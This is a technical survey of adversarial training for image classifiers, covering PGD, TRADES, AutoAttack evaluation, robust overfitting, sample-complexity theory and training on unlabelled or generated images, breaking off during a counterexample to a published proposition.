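# Generated training data for adversarial robustness, and why even random synthetic images can help

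## Adversarial training and the demand for more data

An image classifier can score well on ordinary photographs and still fail on altered copies that look identical to a person. Anyone with access to the network's weights can compute, for almost any picture, a faint pattern that changes the predicted class when added to it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, which includes such examples in the training data. It makes classifiers only partly robust, and how robust they become depends heavily on the number of training images.

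Since 2021, much of the additional data has come from generative models, which learn the statistics of a set of images and then produce new ones. It is puzzling that this helps, because the generator usually learns from the same training set as the classifier and so adds no new photographs. Even samples from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class gave a small gain, though they were too blurry to pass for photographs. Whether that result makes sense, and when generated images help as much as real ones, depends on details of the training procedure and the tests.

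### What an attacker may change

A colour image of 32×32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255, or between 0 and 1 after division by 255. A perturbation δ is a second list of 3,072 numbers, which the attacker adds to the first. It is norm-bounded if its size under a chosen norm is at most a limit ε.

The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may move each of the 3,072 values up or down independently by as much as eight of the 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and its usual limit is 128/255, about 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker could move one value by 128 steps or every value by a little over two. A full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so a defence tuned to one norm need not hold under the other.

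These limits are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers chose them so that an image's true label should stay the same anywhere within the allowed set. It also calls resistance to such small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness in any wider sense.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form it still has. They look for network weights θ that solve

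$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image and y its label, both drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. The set 𝒮 contains the allowed perturbations, and L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

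Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent, or PGD. The procedure starts from a random δ inside 𝒮 and repeats the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y))\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and every value moves by the step size η. The projection then brings any value that has left the permitted range back into it. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used ten steps of 2/255 each in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, enough to cross the whole ℓ∞ range. They warn that training with fewer than seven steps often produces networks that resist the attack only because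 their gradients mislead it, and they found no significant improvement from more than ten. Ten steps add ten forward and backward passes through the network to every update of the weights.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether such a crude search is good enough by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found many different local maxima, all with nearly the same loss, and conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under this attack.

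Many later results use a variant called TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \ell_{\text{ce}}(f(x;\theta),\,y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,f(x;\theta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unperturbed image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions with and without the perturbation, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. It doesn't use the true label, so it penalises any change in prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The constant β controls the trade-off between clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed test images classified correctly) and stability. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 by Gowal and colleagues, TRADES raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.91% and lowered clean accuracy from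 about 85% to about 83%.

*VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, finds that the newest robust models come closer than early ones did to the clean accuracy of ordinary networks, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. Some of those images may be misclassified under perturbations that the attack didn't find. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make it too high.

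Croce and Hein (2020) retested 49 published models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Mądry and colleagues' network did much better, at 44.04%.

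Most of the original evaluations had relied on PGD or a weaker attack. Croce and Hein attribute PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any classification. On one published model, dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

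Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes, whose value does not change when someone rescales the output scores;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
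- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all, only up to 5,000 queries to the network.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because some models resist one kind of attack almost completely but fail against another.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on this test. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each submitted model, and if another attack finds more failures, they also list the lower robust accuracy. They admit only deterministic networks that have usable gradients and run no optimisation loop at test time, because defences that break these rules usually make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. They also mark entries trained on extra data, which gives a clear advantage. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still described RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its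 kind.

Weak tests can overstate robustness even in a careful study. Gowal and colleagues trained one large network with a competing loss and measured 71.08% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 60.63% under their stronger set of attacks. That drop is larger than almost any gain from extra data, so comparisons of training data are unreliable unless the test is strong.

### The datasets and the networks

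Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset small enough for researchers to repeat a compute-intensive training procedure many times. They use four other datasets mainly to check whether a result also holds outside CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Classes | Training images | Usual ℓ∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 | 8/255 |
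| CIFAR-100 | Finer categories of objects and animals | 32×32 | 100 | 50,000 | 8/255 |
| SVHN | House-number digits from street photographs | 32×32 | 10 | About 73,000 | 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | Reduced photographs from ImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 100,000 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | Photographs from the web | Varies, often cropped to 224×224 | 1,000 | About 1.28 million | 4/255 |

The networks are mostly residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry the signal past groups of layers. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and is the small model in most comparisons. WRN-28-10 is a "wide" residual network with 28 layers, each ten times the basic width, and 36 million parameters. WRN-70-16 has 70 layers, each sixteen times the basic width, and 267 million parameters. ViT-B, the base size of the Vision Transformer, instead cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Larger networks reach higher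 robust accuracy on the same data.

### Robust overfitting and the failure of augmentation

Practitioners of ordinary deep learning often train for as long as they can, and this rarely hurts test accuracy. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust accuracy on the test set falls late in training while performance on the training set keeps improving. They found this on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, under both norms, and called it robust overfitting.

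Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) plot a typical case for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. Two thirds of the way through training, they cut the learning rate to a tenth. Robust test accuracy jumps, then begins to decline shortly afterwards. Clean accuracy keeps rising on both the training and test sets, so tracking it alone would not reveal the problem.

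The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the moment when robust accuracy on a separate validation set was highest. Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, including regularisation and data augmentation, but none on its own significantly improved on early stopping. However, when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 more images to the training set, robust overfitting disappeared. This suggests that a shortage of data causes the problem, and there are theoretical reasons to expect robust learning to need more examples than ordinary learning.

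Data augmentation extends a limited dataset by altering its existing images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already uses random horizontal flips and crops that shift the image slightly. Ordinary training benefits from stronger augmentations such as Cutout, which blanks out a patch, CutMix, which pastes in a patch from another image, and MixUp, which blends two images. By 2020, three groups had tried such techniques in adversarial training, and all three reported no benefit beyond flips and crops.

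Rebuffi and colleagues found that the missing ingredient was weight averaging. Alongside the weights θ that training updates, one keeps a running average

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

with τ just below 1, for instance 0.995, and uses θ′ for testing. An average of this kind is only as good as the weights that go into it. With flips and crops alone, robust accuracy starts to fall soon after the learning rate drops, so the average absorbs steadily worse weights. MixUp reaches a lower peak than flips and crops, but stays there. Its averaged network goes on improving and ends up ahead. Earlier experimenters had compared methods by their best single set of weights, and on that measure the bolder augmentations really did offer nothing.

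CutMix with weight averaging did best, at 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was 2.93 points above the previous best without extra data, but still well below the accuracy possible with extra photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues plausibly suggest that augmentation falls short because an augmented image remains close to its original, so it adds little that the training set lacks.

### What extra photographs were worth

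In 2020, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 150 robust networks and then combined the choices that had worked: TRADES, weight averaging, a smooth activation function and the large WRN-70-16 network. With the CIFAR-10 training set alone, this recipe reached 57.14% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. Adding extra real images raised robust accuracy to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

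The two runs also differed in learning-rate schedule and batch size, but the extra photographs very likely account for most of the 8.73-point gap. The schedule probably explains little, since changing it with extra data and the same large network changed the score by only 0.24 points. The group's plainer baseline on a WRN-28-10 shows a gap of similar size, scoring 50.80% without extra images and 58.41% with them. On CIFAR-100, the large network scored 30.03% without extra images and 36.88% with them.

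The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32×32 web images that Torralba, Fergus and Freeman described in 2008. CIFAR-10 is a labelled selection from that collection, so the remaining images match it unusually well. Gowal and colleagues selected the extra images using a procedure that Carmon and colleagues had introduced in 2019. They removed duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images, scored the rest with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes. They used the classifier's predictions as labels, which are called pseudo-labels because no person has checked them.

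Even real images help only if they are relevant to the task. In a test with a WRN-28-10, adding 200,000 images gave 57.29% robust accuracy, 500,000 gave 59.12% and a million gave 58.89%. The slight fall at the end could be due to chance, but the second half million images brought no improvement. Images further down the selection ranking are less likely to show any of the ten classes.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) notes that 80 Million Tiny Images contained offensive images and that its creators withdrew it for that reason. The best robust networks for CIFAR-10 thus depended on a dataset that was no longer supposed to be used. Most other classification problems had never had a comparable collection of matching photographs.

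### Training on generated images

The 2021 paper tried to close the gap without any outside images. Earlier defences such as Defense-GAN had used generative models against adversarial examples, but attacks adapted to these defences broke them. In ordinary training, the common belief was that generated samples lack diversity and that a classifier trained on them cannot match one trained on the originals.

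Gowal and colleagues leave the defence itself alone and change only the training data. They first train two models on the original training set, which for CIFAR-10 means the 50,000 images and nothing else: a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier. Then they draw a large number of samples from the generative model, typically a million, and let the ordinary classifier assign a pseudo-label to each. Finally they train the robust classifier adversarially on a mixture of original and generated images. The objective is

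$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \ell_{\text{ce}}(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \ell_{\text{ce}}(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,f_{\text{NR}}(x))\Big]$$

The first expectation is adversarial training as before, over the original images in 𝒟_train with their true labels y. The second has the same form, but its images come from 𝒟̂, the generative model's approximation of the true data distribution, and each label is f_NR(x), the prediction of the non-robust classifier. That classifier labels each image before the attack perturbs it, so its accuracy on clean images matters much more than its weakness to adversarial examples. Ordinary classifiers are more accurate than robust ones on clean images, and the one used for labelling in these experiments scored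 95.68% on the CIFAR-10 test set.

The mixing factor α lies between 0 and 1 and is, in practice, the share of original images in each batch. At α = 1 the second term vanishes, leaving ordinary adversarial training, and at α = 0 the robust classifier trains only on generated images. With α = 0.3 and batches of 1,024, about 307 images are originals and 717 are generated. Because there are 50,000 originals and a million generated images, each original appears between eight and nine times as often as each generated one. A high α keeps the training data realistic but repeats what the training set already contains.

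For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Gowal and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy terms with the TRADES loss and averaged the weights with τ = 0.995. They also trained a WRN-28-10 ten times without generated images. Its robust accuracy was 54.44% ± 0.39 points, and a small gain from generated data has to be compared with that variation.

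## Theory: how many examples robust learning needs

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, partly for a statistical reason that doesn't depend on neural networks. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) isolated this reason in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, using a problem simple enough to solve on paper. Most later arguments about extra data for robustness start from their model.

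### Two Gaussian classes

The model has two equally likely classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. An example x is a list of d numbers, drawn from

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The two classes form round clouds centred at μ and −μ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector μ has Euclidean length √d, so a typical coordinate has a mean of about +1 or −1. The learner has to estimate μ from n labelled examples.

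Schmidt and colleagues prove three things about this model:

- **One example can be enough for clean accuracy.** Take a single labelled example, set w = yx, and classify new points by the sign of w·x. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), the error is at most 1% with high probability. The constant in their proof is about 1/10.7.
- **Averaging more examples gives robustness.** Let w be the average of yx over n examples, and let σ be at most d^(1/4)/32. Then the error under ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε is at most 1% once n reaches 64ε²√d, for any ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. Below that range, one example is enough.
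- **No other method needs far fewer.** Suppose μ itself is random, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution. Then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) as long as n is at most ε²σ²/(8 log d). With σ proportional to d^(1/4), that limit grows as ε²√d/log d.

A classifier with an error of ½ does no better than one that always gives the same answer. Up to the logarithmic factor, the number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows with the square root of the dimension, while clean accuracy needs only one example whatever the dimension.

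The proof of the third result constructs an attack. After n training examples, the best estimate of μ is their average, shrunk toward zero. If no coordinate of this estimate exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every test example of the first class and add it to every test example of the second. Given the training data, both classes then follow the same distribution centred at zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attack works against every learning algorithm because the perturbation depends only on the training examples.

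### A worked example

For a linear classifier w, the errors have an exact formula. The score w·x of an example from the positive class is normally distributed with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. An attacker who may move every coordinate by ε pushes each one against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The robust error is therefore

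$$\Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting ε to zero gives the clean error.

The table uses d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, with μ all ones, σ = d^(1/4) ≈ 7.44 and ε = 0.25. It gives the errors for a typical average of n labelled examples. The clean margin is w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂), and the attack reduces it by ε‖w‖₁ / (σ‖w‖₂). Both are in standard deviations of the score.

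| Labelled examples n | Clean margin | Cost of the attack | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 16.1% | 68.9% |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.49 | 4.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 2.91 | 1.49 | 0.18% | 7.7% |
| 30 | 4.41 | 1.51 | under 0.001% | 0.18% |
| μ known exactly | 7.44 | 1.86 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

With one example, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 7.44, so almost all of w is noise. This does limited damage on clean data because some weights are too high and others too low, and over 3,072 coordinates the errors nearly cancel in w·μ. They don't cancel under attack, because the attacker gains from every large weight, including those that are large only because of noise. The average absolute weight is about 6.0, so the attack removes 0.25 × 6.0 = 1.5 per coordinate from a signal of 1. With ten examples, the average absolute weight falls to about 2.05,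 and the attack removes only about half the signal.

The attack reduces the margin by about 1.5 standard deviations, regardless of how many examples the learner has. Extra examples help by enlarging the clean margin. A clean margin of 0.99 standard deviations already gives 84% clean accuracy, but the attack makes that margin negative.

The example also shows why the number of training examples needed for robustness grows with √d. With σ = d^(1/4), a single training example gives a clean error of about 16% in any high dimension. The noise in each weight, σ/√n, determines whether the attack exceeds the signal, so n has to grow in proportion to σ², which is √d. A 224×224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so robust learning in this model would take seven times as many training examples.

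For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the gap is modest. Robust error takes about seven examples to reach the 16% that clean error reaches with one, and 30 to reach the 0.18% that clean error reaches with ten. The lower bound in this example rules out learning only from fewer than 0.05 examples, which is no restriction. Images would need nearly four million values each before it ruled out learning from one example. The upper bound is 222 examples, at a noise level so low that the formula gives almost perfect robustness after one. The theorems establish how the number of examples needed grows, and shouldn't be read as a count of the images that CIFAR-10 lacks.

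### Limits of the square-root claim

Schmidt and colleagues showed in the same paper that the gap depends on the kind of data. In their second model, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1 and has a slightly better than even chance of matching the example's class. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and can then be robust after a single example. Similarly, a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

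They also give two reasons the bound might not apply to real photographs. The noise could be much smaller than the model assumes, or the learner could have prior knowledge about μ. The lower bound is an average over all possible directions of μ, so an algorithm may do well on the few that correspond to real images while failing on the rest. Convolutional networks already have some prior knowledge built in, because they process neighbouring pixels together.

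*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) narrows the claim further with a more general model, in which ordinary learning can itself be hard and takes n₀ examples to bring the clean error down to a third. Robust learning then takes on the order of ε²√(d/n₀) times as many examples, so the extra factor shrinks as the ordinary problem gets harder. The analysis applies when d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.25, n₀ must therefore be well below 12. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers need hundreds or thousands of images, so the theorem doesn't cover them even if one accepts Gaussian clouds as a model of the images.

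Experiments suggest that real images behave similarly. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and on all three, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. SVHN was the most informative because it has more than 600,000 training examples when its extra images are included. Clean accuracy levelled off there long before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, their network fitted the training set almost perfectly even under attack, but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. This is a failure to generalise, for which more data is the natural remedy.

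### Why the extra examples need no labels

In 2019, several groups independently noticed that the missing examples need not come with labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give the most general reason. If an attacked image ends up in the wrong class, then either the classifier was wrong about the original image or the attack changed its prediction. Hence

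$$\underbrace{P\big[\exists\,\delta\in\mathcal{S}:\ f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]}_{\text{robust error}}\ \le\ \underbrace{P\big[f(x)\neq y\big]}_{\text{clean error}}\ +\ \underbrace{P\big[\exists\,\delta\in\mathcal{S}:\ f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big]}_{\text{instability}}$$

The last term contains no label, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate and reduce it. It also accounts for most of the error under attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87% of clean images correctly but only 46% under attack, so changed predictions made up 41 points of its 54% error. TRADES splits its loss the same way. The inequality doesn't give the number of unlabelled images needed, though, because the instability term is a probability over the true distribution, not over a finite sample.

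For the two-Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues do give a number. Their method, self-training, has two steps. The learner first computes w from the n labelled examples as before and uses it to assign pseudo-labels ỹᵢ to m unlabelled examples. It then averages the products ỹᵢxᵢ to get the final classifier. Each xᵢ is yᵢμ plus some noise eᵢ, so

$$w_{\text{final}} = \gamma\,\mu + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\tilde{y}_i e_i$$

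where γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. A wrong pseudo-label counts against μ and makes γ smaller. But a linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights, and γμ points in the right direction as long as γ is positive. The second term averages out as m grows. A mediocre classifier can therefore label the data for a much better one.

In the worked example, a single labelled example produces pseudo-labels that are wrong 16% of the time, so γ is about 0.68. The noise has to be smaller by the same factor, so each unlabelled example is worth about γ² ≈ 0.46 of a labelled one. Roughly 22 unlabelled examples are therefore as useful as ten labelled ones and bring the robust error to about 8%. If a third of the pseudo-labels were wrong, each unlabelled example would still be worth a ninth of a labelled one.

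Carmon and colleagues' theorem gives a far more conservative bound. With n₀ labelled examples, 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled examples guarantee a robust error of at most 0.1%, whereas 4ε²√(n₀d) labelled examples are enough for the same guarantee. The unlabelled count is 72 times larger whatever the dimension, and much of that gap probably comes from loose bounds in the proof.

Two parallel results reach the same conclusion. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) analyses nearly the same procedure in Schmidt and colleagues' original setting. It shows that one labelled example plus a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones brings the robust error to 1%. Zhai and colleagues find the direction in which the unlabelled examples vary most, which is the line through μ and −μ, and use one labelled example to decide which end is positive, so they don't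 need pseudo-labels. Their guarantee is weaker because it needs a number of unlabelled examples proportional to d rather than √d.

### Experiments with unlabelled photographs

All three groups tested the idea by hiding the labels of part of a dataset and comparing the result with training on the same images with their labels. The last column below gives the gain from the unlabelled images as a share of the gain from the labelled ones. Each group used its own networks, perturbation sizes and attacks, so the accuracies are comparable only within a row. All the attacks were weaker than AutoAttack.

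| Study and dataset | Labelled + unlabelled images | Labelled part only | With unlabelled images | All labels | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4,000 + 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN | 1,000 + 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN | 73,000 + 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |
| Zhai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 + 45,000 | 30.5% | 33.5% | 50.0% | 15% |
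| Zhai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 + 40,000 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 40% |

Uesato and colleagues claim that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images gave. The accuracies they report imply slightly less, 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. The more precise figures in their paper, 97.6% and 97.9%, appear to be ratios of the final accuracies rather than of the gains. The difference is small and doesn't change their main point.

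Zhai and colleagues' much lower shares probably come from their pseudo-labels. They used the robust network's own predictions as it trained, and that network classified only 60% to 73% of clean test images correctly. Carmon and colleagues first trained a separate ordinary classifier and kept its labels fixed. Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 and found fixed labels significantly better when there were many unlabelled images. They got their best results, shown in the table, by combining both.

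Pseudo-labels can still help when many of them are wrong. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Uesato and colleagues reduced the ordinary classifier's training set from 20,000 images to as few as 500, which raised its error rate from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy hardly changed up to an error rate of 23%. Even at 48%, the robust network was 6.3 points better than one trained without unlabelled images. In ordinary training with the same kind of pseudo-labels, accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each additional point of label error. These results fit the idea that the network mostly learns stability from the extra images, and that correct labels matter little for this.

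Hiding labels guarantees that the unlabelled images come from the right distribution. Carmon and colleagues also tried the more realistic case, in which the unlabelled images have to come from another source. They selected images from the Tiny Images collection using a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these", because most of the collection shows none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Adding the 500,000 selected images to CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 55.4% for the earlier TRADES model to 62.5%, under a PGD attack tuned against the new network. A fifth as many images gave about half the gain. With all 500,000, they needed labels for only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 images to beat a network trained on all 50,000 labelled ones. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the additional images improve robustness only when combined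 with adversarial training.

Poorly selected images can reduce robustness. Uesato and colleagues chose their Tiny Images by search keyword and then by the confidence of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 53.35% with 200,000 images but only 48.99% with 500,000, below the 52.58% of the TRADES model that used none. They attribute the drop to images from outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues' "none of these" class may be one reason why their half million images helped. They also filled half of every batch with original CIFAR-10 images, which would have limited the damage from bad ones.

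In their theory, self-training still works when only a share ρ of the unlabelled examples carries any signal about the classes, but the total number required grows by a factor of 1/ρ². If half are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many.

### Why the theorems do not carry over to generated data

Training on generated images is almost identical to self-training, except that samples from a generative model replace the unlabelled photographs. However, the proofs assume that the unlabelled examples come from the true distribution and are independent of the labelled ones. Generated images satisfy neither condition, because the generator only approximates the true distribution and was trained on the same images as the classifier.

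The second failure is more serious in the two-Gaussian model. Suppose the learner has ten labelled examples and fits a generator to them by estimating μ as their average, μ̂. The generator then produces labelled samples centred at μ̂ and −μ̂. If the learner trains on these samples alone, its new average is μ̂ plus fresh sampling noise. Training on ten generated samples gives a classifier as good as training on five real examples would. With a million, the new average is almost exactly μ̂, and the robust error is the same 7.7% as before. Averaging can't remove the error in μ̂ because all the generated samples share it, whereas each unlabelled real example has its own noise, which averages out.

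Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every procedure that turns n examples into a classifier. Fitting a generator to those examples, sampling from it and training on the samples is one such procedure. Where the bound applies, generated data therefore can't reduce the number of real examples that robust learning needs, however good the generator is.

Generated images could still help a real network in two ways. First, they might help it use the information in its training set better. The bound limits the best possible use of n images, and adversarial training may fall well short of that limit. In the Gaussian model, averaging already extracts the useful information from the examples, but a network that overfits its training set does not. Second, the generator may add prior knowledge. The lower bound assumes that μ could point in any direction, whereas an image generator's design makes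 some kinds of pictures more likely than others. If those kinds of pictures resemble real photographs, the samples can contain information that the classifier would not have learned from the training set alone.

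## Theory: when data from the wrong distribution is good enough

Samples from a generative model never exactly follow the true distribution, so a theory of generated data has to explain how inaccurate the generator can be before its samples stop helping.

### Four conditions

Gowal and colleagues compare two ideal classifiers. Let 𝒳 be the set of realistic images and f⋆ the function that gives each of them its true label. One classifier minimises the robust error on the real distribution 𝒟. The other minimises it on the generator's distribution 𝒟̂, with labels from the ordinary classifier f_NR:

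$$\theta^{\star}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ P_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\exists\,\delta\in\mathcal{S}:\ f(x+\delta;\theta)\neq f^{\star}(x)\big]$$

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ P_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\big[\exists\,\delta\in\mathcal{S}:\ f(x+\delta;\theta)\neq f_{\text{NR}}(x)\big]$$

Gowal and colleagues use four conditions to determine when θ̂ does as well on real images as θ⋆. They assume throughout that no allowed perturbation turns a realistic image into a realistic image of another class. In the conditions, P and P̂ are probabilities under the real and the generated distribution.

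| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate labeller | f_NR(x) = f⋆(x) for every x in 𝒳 | The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly |
| Matching distribution | P̂(W) = P(W) for every measurable subset W of 𝒳 | The generator produces each kind of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs in real data |
| No adversarial samples | P̂(W) = 0, where W contains every x + δ with x in 𝒳, δ in 𝒮 and f_NR(x + δ) ≠ f_NR(x) | The generator never produces a perturbed copy of a realistic image that changes the labeller's answer |
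| Coverage | P̂(W) > 0 for every open subset W of 𝒳 | The generator can produce something close to any realistic image |

Proposition 1 covers classifiers of limited capacity, meaning that the network can represent only some functions. For these classifiers, an accurate labeller and a matching distribution are enough for θ̂ to perform as well as θ⋆. The proof takes one line, because both formulas above describe the same problem under these two conditions, and it works for any capacity. The result isn't surprising, since a perfect generator would be a source of fresh photographs.

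Proposition 2 replaces the matching distribution with two weaker conditions, no adversarial samples and coverage. It assumes a classifier of infinite capacity, which can represent any function. The proof starts from the absence of label conflicts around realistic images and concludes that some classifier has zero robust error on the generated data. Such a classifier agrees with the labeller on every image the generator can produce, and its answer doesn't change under adversarial perturbation. Coverage extends this to realistic images, which the labeller always labels correctly, so the robust error on real data is also zero.

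If this is correct, it doesn't matter how often the generator produces realistic images, as long as it sometimes does. Gowal and colleagues use the result to explain why samples from a class-conditional Gaussian fit can help. A network with limited capacity has to use some of it on unrealistic images, so a better generator should matter more for small networks. Gowal and colleagues consider the condition that rules out adversarial samples mild, since random sampling rarely produces such images. Even strong attacks that use only a network's outputs need thousands of queries to find one.

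Rebuffi and colleagues first gave the three conditions of Proposition 2 in a preprint appendix called "Randomness is Enough". The preprint later became two conference papers, and the one by Gowal and colleagues has the more cautious heading "Randomness might be enough".

The same framework explains the trade-off in choosing the mixing factor α. Adding original images to the batches is equivalent to using a better labeller, which is always correct on the training set, and a better generator, which returns a training image with probability α. Both changes bring the training data closer to meeting the conditions. At α = 1, however, the combined distribution contains only 50,000 fixed images and excludes almost all other realistic images. The propositions don't determine the best α, because they compare exact averages over whole distributions and ignore sample size.

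### A counterexample to Proposition 2

The proof has a gap. Banning adversarial samples prevents label conflicts around realistic images, but the training error also includes unrealistic images, whose labels can conflict with one another. The following counterexample is not from the published papers, but readers can check it by hand.

Let an "image" be a single number and let ε be 0.5. Half of the realistic images lie between 0.75 and 0.85 and have the label +1. The other half lie between −0.85 and −0.75 and have the label −1. The labeller gives −1 to negative numbers and +1 to all others. The generator draws 90% of its samples from between −0.1 and 0, 5% evenly from −1 to 0, and 5% evenly from 0 to 1.

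All three conditions hold. The labeller classifies every realistic image correctly. An attacker can push a realistic image no closer to zero than 0.25 or −0.25, and no such push changes the labeller's answer. The generator reaches every part of both realistic ranges. A perfectly robust classifier exists, namely the one that switches from −1 to +1 at zero.

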